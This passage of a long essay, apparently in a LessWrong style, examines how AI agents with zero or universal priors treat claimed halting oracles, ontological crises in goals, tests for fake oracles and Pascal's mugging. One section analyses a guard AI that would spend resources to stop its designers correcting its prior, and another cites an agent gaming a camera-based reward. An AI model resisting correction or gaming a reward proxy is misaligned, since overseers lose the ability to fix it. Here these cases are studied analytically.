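At a fee of 1, the agent with a prior of 1/1,000 and the agent with a zero prior both refuse the inspection. But if a genuine box were worth 10,000 units instead of 100, the agent with the 1/1,000 prior would pay nearly 10 for the inspection. The agent with a zero prior would refuse even if a genuine box could save the planet, because it is sure the inspector will find a fake.

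An agent that used M would not necessarily refuse to pay the fee. "The inspector reports a genuine box" is a finite piece of data, so M gives it a positive probability, and some of M's programs predict that boxes that pass inspection will keep giving useful answers. If those programs have enough weight, the agent will pay. The strict refusal comes from an agent that chooses among physical models and gives the true one no probability.

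Even so, M may undervalue the inspection, and dominance won't correct the error because it applies only to the data the agent receives. An agent that thinks the boxes are useless and leaves them sealed will correctly predict that it will keep seeing sealed boxes. Its forecast of what a box would have done is wrong, but the error never adds to its prediction loss because the forecast is never tested.

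In the comments on *does solomonoff always win*, Dai worried that an AI with M as its prior might not exploit a halting oracle as well as a human would. He suggested that a human could win a guessing game about the digits of Omega by asking the oracle for them. Another reader answered that "if you have access to a halting oracle, ask it for Omega" is a computable rule, so it is already among M's programs and the AI should converge on the right digits. That seems right for an AI that has been consulting the oracle. Whether an AI would start consulting it depends on what the AI expects to learn, and no theorem about M guarantees that it will explore enough to do so.

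### Choices that can't be undone

The post author's comments also describe a game in which no amount of learning helps. In the first round, the player chooses 1 or −1. The universe then also chooses 1 or −1, and in every later round the player receives the product of the two numbers. The player therefore gains a point per round for ever if the two numbers match, and loses a point per round for ever if they don't. Choosing at random can't guarantee an expected gain, because the universe may favour whichever number the player is less likely to pick. Yet of two very simple players, one choosing 1 and the other −1, one would have made the right choice. A player that chose wrongly learns of its mistake immediately, and then predicts every later payoff perfectly.

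Selling the boxes could be a decision of this kind if the aliens leave after a refusal and never come back. Relying on a box's answer could be another. Suppose engineers want to start a machine that will work safely unless a certain program eventually halts. Starting it gains 10 units if the program never halts and loses 1,000 if it does. The box answers "never halts", and every answer of its that anyone has been able to check was right.

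Someone who is sure that the box is genuine starts the machine. An agent that has excluded oracles might instead believe in the stand-in with a time limit. On that view, the answer leaves open the possibility that the program halts after the limit. If the agent thinks there is a 2% chance of this, starting the machine has an expected payoff of

$$0.98 \times 10 \;-\; 0.02 \times 1000 = -10.2$$

so it leaves the machine off. The two have made the same predictions about every check so far, and neither has a better score. If the box is genuine, the agent gives up 10 units for nothing. If the box has a time limit, the believer is running a risk of ruin that may not show up for centuries.

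### Goals about things nobody observes

AIXI tries to maximise a reward that it observes, so M's predictions cover everything its goal depends on. Other agents might have goals about the state of the world, including parts they never observe. Such an agent has to work out what its hypotheses imply about those parts, and hypotheses that predict the same observations can differ greatly there.

Suppose the guard AI also wants nobody to be held captive, and consider two explanations of the sealed box. In the first, the box is a genuine oracle with nobody inside. In the second, the aliens have filled it with captive mathematicians, perhaps simulated, who work out the answers. Breaking the box open gains 100 units if it frees the mathematicians and nothing if nobody is inside, and it loses 5 units in either case.

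An agent that thinks an oracle is a hundred times as likely as captives gives the captives a probability of about 1%. Breaking the box then has an expected value of about 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent leaves it alone. An agent that excludes oracles and has no other explanation becomes certain that there are captives, so it expects to gain 95 and breaks the box. The two agents predict the box's answers equally well and would have continued to do so.

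With M, there would be many more explanations than these two, and the agent would spread its belief among them according to the length of their programs. That still wouldn't make the unseen contents of the best stand-in true. Dominance lets the excluded hypothesis be replaced by any computable one that predicts well, which is harmless for an agent that cares only about its observations. Here the replacement also decides whom the agent tries to rescue. (Recognising a mathematician inside an arbitrary program is a separate difficulty.)

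### Whether the agent could repair its prior

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a 2010 LessWrong post about why humans can make progress in philosophy, Dai raised the question of whether an AI could correct its own prior. People went from having no concept of probability to Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and then to suspecting that the universal prior is wrong or incomplete. Dai claimed that an expected-utility maximiser programmed with a prior over Turing machines could not realise that its prior was wrong, or that Bayesian updating was the wrong thing to do in some situations. In his view, it also wouldn't try to answer questions about how it ought to reason, and our answers wouldn't persuade it.

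One reader asked what "realising that a prior is wrong" could mean, since the prior fixes how a Bayesian agent's beliefs change. Another expected a lot of experience to outweigh any prior that wasn't completely crazy, which is true of positive priors but not of a zero prior. A further reply was that the agent would quickly learn to trust the oracle's answers, and that it was hard to see what more "believing" in the oracle would involve. This is a good answer for an agent that uses M and cares only about its observations, but a poor one for an agent that has to decide whether there are captives in the box.

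The first reply seems to me too quick as a defence of the agent, though it describes the agent correctly.

Updating can't take the agent outside its prior, but the agent might also rewrite its own program or let its designers do so. The discussion leaves open whether it would want to, though the answer follows from how such an agent makes decisions. It judges a proposed successor by its own current beliefs, and by those beliefs no successor can do better than one that keeps acting on them. The agent could still have a reason to switch, for instance if the new program needed fewer resources to run or somebody offered a reward for changing, but it wouldn't switch because the new program was right about oracles.

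Suppose the designers want to raise the guard AI's probability for a genuine box from 0 to 1/20. With the payoffs in the table, the corrected AI would spend 1 unit to inspect each box. The present AI is certain that every inspection will find a fake, so it sees the correction as a plan to waste 1 unit per box. If the designers instead want to raise the probability to 1/2 and no inspection is available, the corrected AI would buy every box, and the present AI expects each purchase to lose 10 units. It would be willing to spend up to 10 units per box to stop the designers from changing its prior, unless something else in its goals or construction prevented this. It needn't value its prior for its own sake to resist the correction, because the expected loss that makes it refuse a box also gives it a reason to resist.

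An agent that used M might be easier to correct. If its designers had corrected it many times and its rewards had risen each time, M would contain short programs that predict another rise. The agent could then accept the new prior because of that record, even if it had no hypothesis that explained why the new prior was better. This would not help with a first correction, or with one whose benefits the agent will never observe.

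In the 2009 thread, Dai considered two other solutions. The agent might change its prior, but he noted that a Bayesian isn't supposed to do that. Or it might build a hypercomputer and consult it, and the two together might then behave like a larger agent with a non-computable prior. Building one would avoid the need for a correction, but an agent that is sure hypercomputers are impossible won't put any resources into it.

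The other was Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Its proofs start from fixed axioms about the environment, which serve as its prior. If those axioms imply that the world is computable, the machine can't prove that it would gain by preparing for a non-computable world, unless the axioms are inconsistent. Dai thought a machine should also look for improvements that are likely but not provable, since people can reason under mathematical uncertainty, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a machine reason this way.

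## When new physics replaces the terms in which a goal is written

A guard AI whose goal is that nobody be held captive needs a model of the world that includes people. If it has to give up that model, it may no longer be able to tell what its goal means.

Dai's 2012 post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* illustrates this with a household robot that collects spare change. The robot's world model consists of everyday objects, and its utility function gives a value to each arrangement of them. A prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics. The utility function was written for objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error, and the robot crashes.

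In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) uses "ontology" to mean the model with which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. An agent has an ontological crisis when it must replace the ontology its goal refers to. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology that doesn't include atoms, its definition of temperature no longer refers to anything.

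In an ontological crisis, the states themselves change, and the agent needs a new utility function to keep pursuing the same goal. In ordinary learning, such as when the robot finds out that a coin is under the sofa, it changes the probabilities of states that its utility function already covers. A crisis also differs from the owner reprogramming the robot to collect buttons, which changes the goal itself. Rao Pärnpuu's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), describes the task as connecting ontologies to goals so that a change of ontology doesn't change a goal's effect. A bad translation of the goal into the new ontology would therefore change the goal by accident.

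People disagree about which changes are big enough to count as an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai thinks this is at most a mild case, because a world of people and matter is much like the believer's old world with the number of gods set to zero.

De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids the problem because its possible observations stay the same whatever it believes about physics. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) gives the example of an agent rewarded when smiling faces appear on its video input. A capable agent would very likely put a photograph in front of the camera.

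### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc uses two models, an old one called O₀ and a new one called O₁, each with a finite set of hidden states. At every step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to its next state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix $T^x$ contains the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state. Both models have the same actions and observations but different hidden states.

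The goal is a utility function U on the old states. To carry it over, de Blanc looks for a mapping φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old ones. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} \varphi(o \mid s)\, U(o)$$

The mapping φ should depend on how the models behave, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so.

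De Blanc also uses a second mapping, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse of φ. With both mappings, either model can simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one translates the new state into old states, applies the action there, and translates the result back. This should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. A state and its translation should also produce similar observations.

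He measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is the extra log loss to expect from predicting with Q when P is true, and adds it up over the columns of each matrix. The best pair of mappings minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi\, T_1^x \varphi^{-1}) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

(The formula in the paper has an extra mapping in each of the last two terms, but the matrices would then generally be the wrong sizes to multiply. De Blanc's text describes the version above.)

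De Blanc's worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which starts from random mappings and improves them in small steps, and took the best of ten runs. The resulting φ maps each end to the corresponding old end, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

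This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see the ends. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same φ would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would go to the fourth cell, which is still one step from the right end but three steps from the left end instead of two. Whether the designer would have preferred the middle cell depends on why the designer chose the third cell, and φ contains no information about that.

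De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. He leaves continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and changes in sensors to others.

### When the new model is non-computable

De Blanc doesn't discuss computability, and the consequences below are not from his paper. Non-computable physics and ontological crises can occur separately. If the fine-structure constant turned out to have non-computable digits, goals about atoms would keep their meaning. The change from classical to quantum physics can cause an ontological crisis even though programs can calculate the predictions of both.

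We can construct a case with both problems from the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) proposed as a test for theories of agents. Diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose physicists discover that carbon atoms are stable patterns in an underlying field, and that the fine detail of this field encodes a program in every lump of diamond. When heated, a lump cracks if its program would eventually halt and stays whole if the program would run forever. In the old model, a lump was either flawed or sound, and heating showed which.

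A model with finitely many states contains finitely many probabilities, so it is non-computable only if one of those probabilities is a non-computable number. De Blanc's method could use a close approximation of that number. But the new physics has to distinguish infinitely many programs, so it needs infinitely many states. Translating a lump into "flawed" and back loses the information about which program it carried. Every program adds to the total that de Blanc minimises, and the total is infinite for every mapping, so minimising it can't select a mapping. A designer could give some states less weight to keep the total finite, but would then have to justify the weights.

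The mapping may also be non-computable. φ predicts correctly which lumps will crack only if it maps a lump to "flawed" exactly when the lump's program halts, so computing φ for every lump would solve the halting problem. A program could approximate φ by treating each lump as sound until the lump's program halts, but there would be no general way to know when the revisions were finished. The agent could test a lump by heating it, but this would destroy the lump if it were flawed.

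If the agent wants only sound diamonds, the translated utility inherits the difficulty. Imagine a factory that chooses each lump's program by tossing a coin for every bit. The probability that a lump is flawed is then Chaitin's Omega, and the expected utility of making one, counting a sound lump as 1 and a flawed lump as 0, is

$$E[U] = 1 - \Omega$$

Suppose another factory makes sound lumps with a known probability q. Running programs gives only lower bounds for Omega, as it did for Geroch and Hartle's number K, so the agent will eventually find out if the first factory is worse than the second but may never be able to confirm that it is better. This matters only when the two factories' probabilities are very close, because otherwise a few digits of Omega are enough to decide.

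In de Blanc's crisis, the old utility function is undefined in the new model. Here the translated function has a definite value for every lump, but the agent can't always work it out. Some goals have this problem even in a computable world. An ordinary machine could run a program and smash a diamond if the program halted. The value of "this diamond lasts for ever" would then depend on whether the program halts, and the agent can't always determine that, because the halting problem is undecidable. If the goal gave less and less weight to later years, the agent could calculate its value to any accuracy by running the program for long enough, because later events would hardly count.

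### One goal and three priors

How an agent reacts to the new physics depends on whether it can come to believe in it. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* gives an example that closely resembles the case of a zero prior. Its agent, AIXI-atomic, is a variant of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms and wants as much diamond as possible. It therefore gives nuclear and quantum physics a probability of zero. In our universe, the simplest explanation it has left is that an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer.

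The agent would reason about the halting field as it does about quantum physics, except that an atomic computer can imitate the field only up to some time limit. If an experiment exposed the limit, the agent would suppose a larger computer instead, perhaps in an outside universe with its diamonds somewhere else. It would never have an ontological crisis, because it would never adopt an ontology without basic carbon atoms.

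Suppose the agent can build either a press or a transmitter. The press would turn graphite into 100 tonnes of what people call diamond. The transmitter would send an appeal to whoever runs the outer computer, and if that computer exists, the agent expects the appeal to produce 10 tonnes of diamond outside. (These numbers are invented, and according to LessWrong it is not obvious what AIXI-atomic would do.) Earlier experiments have ruled out an ordinary atomic world, leaving only the halting field and the outer computer as explanations.

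The agent with a zero prior on non-computable physics is certain that its world runs on an outer computer, and no later experiment will change its mind. It believes the press would make only simulated diamond, which is worth nothing to it, so it builds the transmitter.

A second agent gives the halting field a tiny prior of $2^{-60}$. Raising the prior achieves nothing, however, if the agent keeps its old utility function and that function gives every state of the field the same value c. If p is the agent's probability for the field, the expected utility of an action a is

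$$p\,c + (1-p)\,E[U \mid a,\ \text{outer computer}]$$

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the agent's choice, even when p is 99.9%. This point appears on LessWrong in a discussion of AIXI-atomic, which behaves the same whether it assigns zero probability or constant utility to worlds without basic carbon atoms.

So suppose the second agent also has a translation that counts carbon patterns in the field as carbon atoms, and that each further experiment doubles the odds in favour of the field.

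| Further experiments | Odds of field to outer computer | Expected tonnes from press | Expected tonnes from transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 56 | 1 to 16 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| 57 | 1 to 8 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| 60 | 1 to 1 | 50 | 5 |

The agent still puts everything into the transmitter after 56 experiments, then switches to putting everything into the press after the 57th. By then it may have melted down its presses for parts. Designers watching it could easily mistake the switch for a change of goals. The switch would probably come much later than the 57th experiment, because a good stand-in for the true theory predicts most experiments equally well.

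The third agent has included the halting field among its hypotheses from the start, with a prior of 1/20, and its designers have already defined diamond under that hypothesis. At first it prefers the transmitter, from which it expects 9.5 tonnes of diamond, to the press, from which it expects 5. A single experiment raises the odds of the halting field from 1:19 to 2:19, and the agent switches to the press. Designers could also prepare a definition for a hypothesis with a probability of $2^{-60}$, but few would bother.

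De Blanc suggests this kind of preparation, in which the programmer specifies a utility function on one understandable ontology and has it translated to all the others before anyone turns the agent on. That requires a list of the other ontologies, and "non-computable physics" covers many possible theories. A definition of diamond for the halting field might be useless under another non-computable law. An agent could even be confident that some law was non-computable without knowing what diamond would be under it, and it would still face a crisis when it learned the details.

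The zero-prior agent sometimes fares better. If the only strange object is the aliens' sealed box, the agent can suppose that the box contains an ordinary computer. Diamonds everywhere else still consist of basic carbon atoms, and the agent keeps making them as its designers intended.

### Finding the diamonds again

AIXI itself could not begin to pursue the diamond goal, because its hypotheses are programs that predict observations and, according to the LessWrong article, there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program. This is the ontology identification problem. Utility rebinding, LessWrong's term for moving a goal from one representation to another, has no agreed formula, and the article reports no known candidates.

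It suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses whose structure people can inspect. A program could then search each hypothesis for a description of diamond, such as things with six parts of one kind that bond to four similar things in a tetrahedron. It could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or ask the programmers when in doubt. These hypotheses are still computable, so the halting field would not be among them. But the search doesn't depend on computability, because a program could recognise tetrahedral bonds in a description of the field without being able to predict which lumps will crack.

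The programmers would consist of field patterns too, so asking them would help only if the agent could still find them. Their answers would also involve judgements of value. LessWrong compares asking whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Whether a flawed lump counts as diamond would be a similar question. The old definition only counts bonds, so it may not give the answer its designers would want.

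A practical machine would not model the world atom by atom. According to LessWrong, it would probably use a model with several levels, representing wings when it designs aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry. It would probably face the problem long before it discovered new physics, whenever it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that someone who values warmth and learns that heat is disordered kinetic energy should by default value that energy as they valued warmth, rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist. If they had adopted an explicit theory that warmth was valuable because of a fluid called caloric, they can go back to their original feeling about warmth and attach it to the correct theory, without having to look for the substance most like caloric.

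On this principle, carbon patterns in the halting field inherit the value of carbon atoms, whether or not the field is computable. But the principle doesn't explain how to find the patterns, and it doesn't help an agent that can't believe in the field. Arbital presents the principle as an appeal to people who are still unsure what to value. It wouldn't persuade an agent that consistently values only basic carbon.

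Soares questions whether the world is computable, and so whether the set of all Turing machines contains our universe. The Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, he says, but the world once looked Newtonian, and a theory of learning shouldn't assume that present-day physics is correct. He doesn't propose a larger set, but he requires that we can inspect each possible world in whatever set we use and rate how well it satisfies our goals. For the halting field and the goal of sound diamonds, such a rating exists but no program can compute it in every case. Soares might accept this, since he expects a full formal theory to be uncomputable and to serve mainly as a guide for practical designs. He also says the problem de Blanc raised remains open.

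People seem to get by without translating their values into the terms of new physics. Dai says we keep thinking in terms of selves, other people and ordinary matter, and consult new physics only when we need a better prediction. A diamond-maker could likewise keep counting lumps as before and heat one to check whether it was sound. This approach assumes nothing about computability. Dai doubts that it would still work in a future with merged minds or huge numbers of copies of one person, where the old categories would no longer fit. He also raises the possibility that no principled translation of human values exists. One commenter suggests that it is much harder to deal with something that turns out not to be real than with something that is merely not fundamental, which would make the diamonds in the halting field the easier case, since they are real.

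*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a theorem about which concepts survive a change of model. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each latent must satisfy mediation, which means that once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice's latent is "natural" if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone determines it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and, given the temperature, the details of distant chunks are independent.

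The theorem shows that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whatever Bob's latent is. The two parts, X₁ and X₂, both contain the information in Alice's latent, and Bob's latent must account for everything the parts share, so it must contain that information too. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each.

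Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem for probability distributions and don't require them to be computable, so it covers the halting field, but the translation it guarantees may be uncomputable. Suppose the two halves of a lump always crack together. Alice's latent is whether the lump is flawed. This latent is natural because either half reveals it and nothing else connects the halves. Bob's latent is the lump's program. If they agree about how often lumps crack, the theorem correctly implies that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but working out Alice's from Bob's means solving the halting problem. Redundancy lets the agent avoid this computation by heating one half to learn about the other.

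Alice and Bob need to make the same predictions only about X₁ and X₂, so the condition doesn't rule out new physics, which people adopt because the old theory predicted something wrongly. When Alice and Bob agree only approximately about X₁ and X₂, the theorem isn't always robust, according to a reply in the comments on the online version of *Natural Latents*.

The reply adds that a version for Solomonoff inductors, developed in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, is robust. That version measures information by the length of the shortest program instead of by probabilities. Any finite record of the halting field has such a program, so the theorem applies to it. But the latents would then be finite strings that help a Turing machine reproduce the record, so the agents would be translating between computable stand-ins. Neither version guarantees that a natural latent exists. Another reader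 of *Natural Latents* remarks that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining, and whether the aliens have shut anyone inside their box is one of them.

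## False claims of oracle powers

The guard AI's job is to prevent fraud. With the payoffs used earlier, its decision about the aliens' box has four possible outcomes:

| | The box is genuine | The box is a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Earth believes the claim and buys | Gains 100 | Loses 10 |
| Earth refuses | Misses a gain of 100 | Loses nothing |

An agent with a zero prior always ends up in the bottom row. No seller can defraud it by claiming that a box is an oracle, however good the demonstration, but it also never benefits from a genuine oracle. Whether the agent gains or loses overall depends on how common honest sellers are. If nobody can test the boxes, buying pays on average when more than one box in eleven is genuine.

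In these figures, a buyer who believes a false claim loses only the price of the box. The real loss could be far greater if engineers relied on a wrong answer, as in the example of the machine that was safe only if a certain program never halted.

The protection is also limited to claims about oracles. If the aliens describe the same fake as a very fast ordinary computer, an agent that assigns a reasonable prior probability to such computers may buy it.

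### How a finite machine can pass for an oracle

The simplest fake is a table of stored answers. Chow points out that any finite list of answers extends to a computable function, for example one that returns 0 for every longer question. There are fewer than $2^{41}$ programs of up to 40 bits, so a table with one bit for each takes about 275 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary disk. Ord's counting trick would need only 41 bits, but running the programs could take longer than any customer would wait. The maker may not know all the answers, but the table only has to be right on the questions an examiner can check.

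A seller who chooses the questions needs to know even less. Suppose the aliens multiply two 300-digit primes and write a program that searches for the smaller prime, halts if it ends in 7, and otherwise loops forever. They already know whether the program halts because they chose the primes. Earth's computers couldn't find the primes in any reasonable time, but anyone can check the answer once the aliens reveal them. The aliens need only multiplication to produce this impressive-looking demonstration. In the test that Leitsch and colleagues propose, the customers collect the questions, which prevents this trick as long as the aliens haven't seen the list or worked out the answers themselves.

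An examiner also can't easily distinguish an oracle from a computer much more powerful than her own. A box with a long time limit, like the stand-in described earlier, is wrong only about programs that halt after the limit. To expose it, the examiner has to find such a program and prove that it halts. The box could also be a radio link to a larger computer.

The terms of sale in Dai's story would make it easier to pass off a fake oracle. At one query per hour, an examiner gets fewer than 9,000 answers a year, and the machine has an hour to compute each one. The delay also hides how long each computation takes, so a fake would show the steady answering time that Leitsch and colleagues count as a good sign.

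### Right about every short program

The hardest fake to deal with is a weak hypercomputer, which is right about all programs up to some length. Taranovsky thought it might have almost all the practical benefits of a true oracle. In *Weak "hyper" computers*, Friedman (2004) hoped such a device would get around Gödel's incompleteness theorem with less preposterous assumptions about measurement and physical theory. Leitsch and colleagues instead use the name for a device that solves computable problems faster than any Turing machine.

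Suppose the box is right about every program of up to 1,000 bits and guesses about longer ones. The aliens' claim is false, but believing it does no harm to a customer who never asks about longer programs. The danger is that she doesn't know the limit and so may ask about a program that exceeds it.

An agent that excludes oracles could still buy this box, because a Turing machine could in principle imitate it. The zero prior therefore doesn't have to deprive Earth of such a device. But an agent that used M would at first strongly doubt that the limit was as high as 1,000 bits, since any program that is right about all those cases must be roughly 1,000 bits long.

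Taranovsky (2004), in *Experimentation, Incompleteness, and Undecidability*, considers a machine that allegedly solves the halting problem and reports that a search for a contradiction in some strong set of axioms will never halt. Chow asked whether such a report supports the axioms or the machine, and Taranovsky answers that it supports both. In his example, mathematicians are 90% sure that the axioms are consistent, and physicists are 89% sure of the theory behind the machine. The machine is right 99% of the time if the theory is true and 50% of the time if it is false. After the report, confidence in the axioms rises to about 99.2% and confidence in the theory to about 93.5%. An agent with a zero prior for the theory would stay at 90% confidence in the axioms.

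The calculation changes if the alternative to a working machine is a dishonest one, a case Taranovsky doesn't consider. Suppose a fake always gives the answer that the customer expects. The same report then lowers confidence in the theory slightly, from 89% to 87.8%, because a fake was certain to give it and a working machine wasn't. (Confidence in the axioms still rises, to 98.7%.)

Taranovsky suggests testing a speculative theory on questions whose answers people already know, such as whether ordinary arithmetic is consistent. This works well for catching honest mistakes, but any competent fraud would know those answers too, so the examiner needs questions that she can answer but the seller can't.

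### Tests for false experts

Economists have studied a similar problem with forecasters. *Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) considers an expert who announces the probability of each outcome before it happens. A test is a rule that can reject the expert at any point, based on the forecasts and outcomes so far. It should rarely reject someone who knows the true probabilities. A false expert knows nothing about the process that generates the outcomes, but can choose forecasts strategically and partly at random.

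Earlier work had shown that a false expert can pass every test of this kind. One simple test gives a penalty point when the outcome the expert thought less likely occurs, gives a credit otherwise, and rejects the expert if the penalties exceed the credits by too much. A false expert can pass by switching at random between forecasts of 1/4 and 3/4, in proportions that depend on past mistakes.

Hu and Shmaya show that the result changes if the false expert has to use a computable strategy. They construct a computable test by going through all such strategies in order. For strategy number m, a program finds a finite sequence of outcomes to which an expert using that strategy would probably assign a very low probability. If that sequence occurs, the test rejects any expert who gave it a probability below $\varepsilon/2^{m+1}$. Someone who knows the true probabilities fails this part of the test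 with probability less than $\varepsilon/2^{m+1}$, and so fails the whole test with probability less than ε. But for every computable false expert, there is some process on which the test almost certainly rejects him.

They also prove that a false expert with a halting oracle can pass any computable test with high probability, whatever the outcomes. Before making each forecast, he has to know that some plan starting with it will pass every later stage of the test, and he can use the oracle to check this.

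Hu and Shmaya write about forecasts, so applying their results to the aliens' box is an inference. The first result protects a customer less than it seems to, because the test catches a particular fraudulent forecaster only if the outcomes happen to follow a sequence that the forecaster considered unlikely. The second suggests a deception that is missing from the table of four cases. Aliens who know nothing about earthquakes could use a genuine halting oracle to pass as experts on them. A guard AI that had ruled out oracles would consider only computable cheats, so it might trust these aliens' forecasts too much.

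### Questioning a stronger prover

An examiner can test a powerful box better by asking it random follow-up questions. Leitsch and colleagues give an example with two networks, each made of points joined by lines. The box claims that the networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. It could prove that two networks were the same by giving the relabelling, but nobody knows a short written proof that works for every pair of different networks.

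The examiner therefore tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the box which one it was. If the networks are different, a powerful enough box can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the box can only guess, and its chance of being right in all of twenty rounds is about one in a million.

This is an interactive proof. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP* = RE*, describe the general setting. A verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power, whom she doesn't trust. She may choose her questions at random, and she accepts a small chance of error. A famous theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that such proofs exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. (Moderate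 here means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

A verifier can check more with two provers who can't communicate than with one, because she can compare their answers as a detective compares the stories of two suspects. *Two prover perfect zero knowledge for MIP* (2024) states the result as MIP = NEXP. This means she can check claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long, too long for her to read, though these problems are all still computable.

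Ji and colleagues went beyond computable problems by letting the two provers share entangled quantum particles. The provers still can't send each other messages, but their measurements can agree in ways that no plan made in advance could reproduce. Their theorem, $\mathrm{MIP}^* = \mathrm{RE}$, shows that a verifier can quickly turn any program into a game with one question for each prover. The provers can win with certainty if the program halts, but no strategy wins more than half the time if it doesn't. Provers who falsely claimed that a program halts would have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of winning twenty games in a row.

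The verifier's work depends on the program's length, not its running time, so she can check that a program halts without waiting for it to finish. Lin (2025) explains in *MIP^co = coRE* that the amount of entanglement the provers need in this construction does grow with the program's running time.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to confirm the answer "never halts". An ordinary program can go through a game's finite quantum strategies one by one and calculate how often each wins. If any strategy wins more than half the time, the search eventually finds one that does. Suppose that every program that never halts also had a game that honest provers could win. An ordinary program could then search for winning strategies in both games at once, and whichever search succeeded would show whether the program in question halts. This would solve the halting problem, so no such games exist. The step-count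 test described earlier can't confirm a true "never halts" either, though it can expose a false one.

This argument relies on the usual model of entanglement, in which each prover holds a separate part of a quantum system. Lin studies a more general model in which both provers act on a single system, as long as the order of their measurements doesn't matter. In that model the result reverses, and the verifier can check "never halts" but not "halts".

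Neither Ji and colleagues nor Lin discusses fraud, but their results have consequences for it. Provers can do anything in the general model that they can do in the usual one. Provers who lie therefore fail Lin's test for "never halts" in both models, though honest provers might fail it too if the usual model is correct. The test for "halts" has a more serious weakness, because Ji and colleagues describe a game that provers win at most half the time in the usual model but can always win in the general one. Aliens whose physics followed the general model might therefore convince a verifier that a program halts when it doesn't.

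An experiment to decide between the models would be very hard. According to Lin, the known game needs question and answer sets with around $10^{20}$ members, and no algorithm can tell in general which games separate the two models.

The assumptions would be hard to satisfy with the aliens' boxes. Earth has one free sample, so a test with two provers would need another box. Nobody could easily rule out a hidden link between two sealed boxes that may use unknown physics. The boxes would also have to contain entangled particles and accept questions about games, but the aliens advertise only answers about programs.

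### Small probabilities and enormous promises

A seller who can't pass a test can promise more instead. Suppose an agent gives the aliens' claim a probability of $2^{-100}$, and they say that the box will bring Earth benefits worth $2^{200}$ units. The expected benefit is

$$2^{-100} \times 2^{200} = 2^{100}$$

An agent that simply maximises expected value would pay almost anything for the box without testing it, but an agent with a zero prior would refuse because it multiplies $2^{200}$ by zero.

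This is a version of Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger first offers to bring back a multiple of the money in Pascal's wallet. Pascal refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less likely it is that he can pay. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, which would remove the limit on what he can deliver. Pascal gives him a one in 10 quadrillion chance of having the powers and keeping his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

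Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, the 2007 post that named the problem, was about an AI that used a bounded version of Solomonoff induction. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our simulated world to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. That number is enormous, but a short program can describe it. Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalize programs for using more time or memory, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky was sure he wouldn't pay, but he couldn't state a rule that justified refusing.

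In the stranger's story, an ordinary computer much larger than our universe runs our world as a program. Because the story involves no oracle, an agent that gives non-computable physics a probability of zero is as exposed to this threat as any other agent.

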